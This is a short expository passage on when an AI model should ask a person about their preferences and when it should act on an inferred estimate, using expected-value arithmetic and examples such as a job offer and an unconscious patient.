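
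Doubt about whether there is a hidden value to discover reduces the value of asking. If the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance of a hidden value that a question would reveal, the information from asking is worth 0.4 × 50p = 20p when the offer is £25. A question that costs 10p is worth asking, but one that costs 30p is not, unless the respondent would also value making the decision themselves.

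Now suppose the assistant has already inferred an exact value from the respondent's choices and has to decide whether to treat it as theirs. Let *p* be the probability that the value is real, *L* the loss from withholding a real answer, and *K* the cost of inventing one. Treating the value as theirs is better on average if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *K*.

If *L* is 50p and *K* is 25p, the assistant needs to be more than one-third sure that the value is real. If *K* is £1, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. Nobody has measured *K*, and it would vary widely. *K* includes the harm of telling people something false about themselves, "correcting" choices that were not mistakes, and no longer consulting them.

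The assistant can avoid most of this drawback by acting on an estimate without reporting it as the respondent's value. Selling the lottery for £25.50 is the best guess if the respondent has a hidden value near £25, and it is permissible if they have none.

For larger decisions, the right approach depends largely on whether the person can reverse the choice or answer a question in time. An assistant can cancel a mistaken restaurant booking, but accepting a job for Ben may close off the other career, so it should ask him even if it is fairly confident of his answer. A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient, but can follow the preferences that the patient's survey answers made clear, instead of discarding all the answers because some are inconsistent. Where those preferences leave several treatments open, the doctor can choose one without recording it as what the patient wanted.
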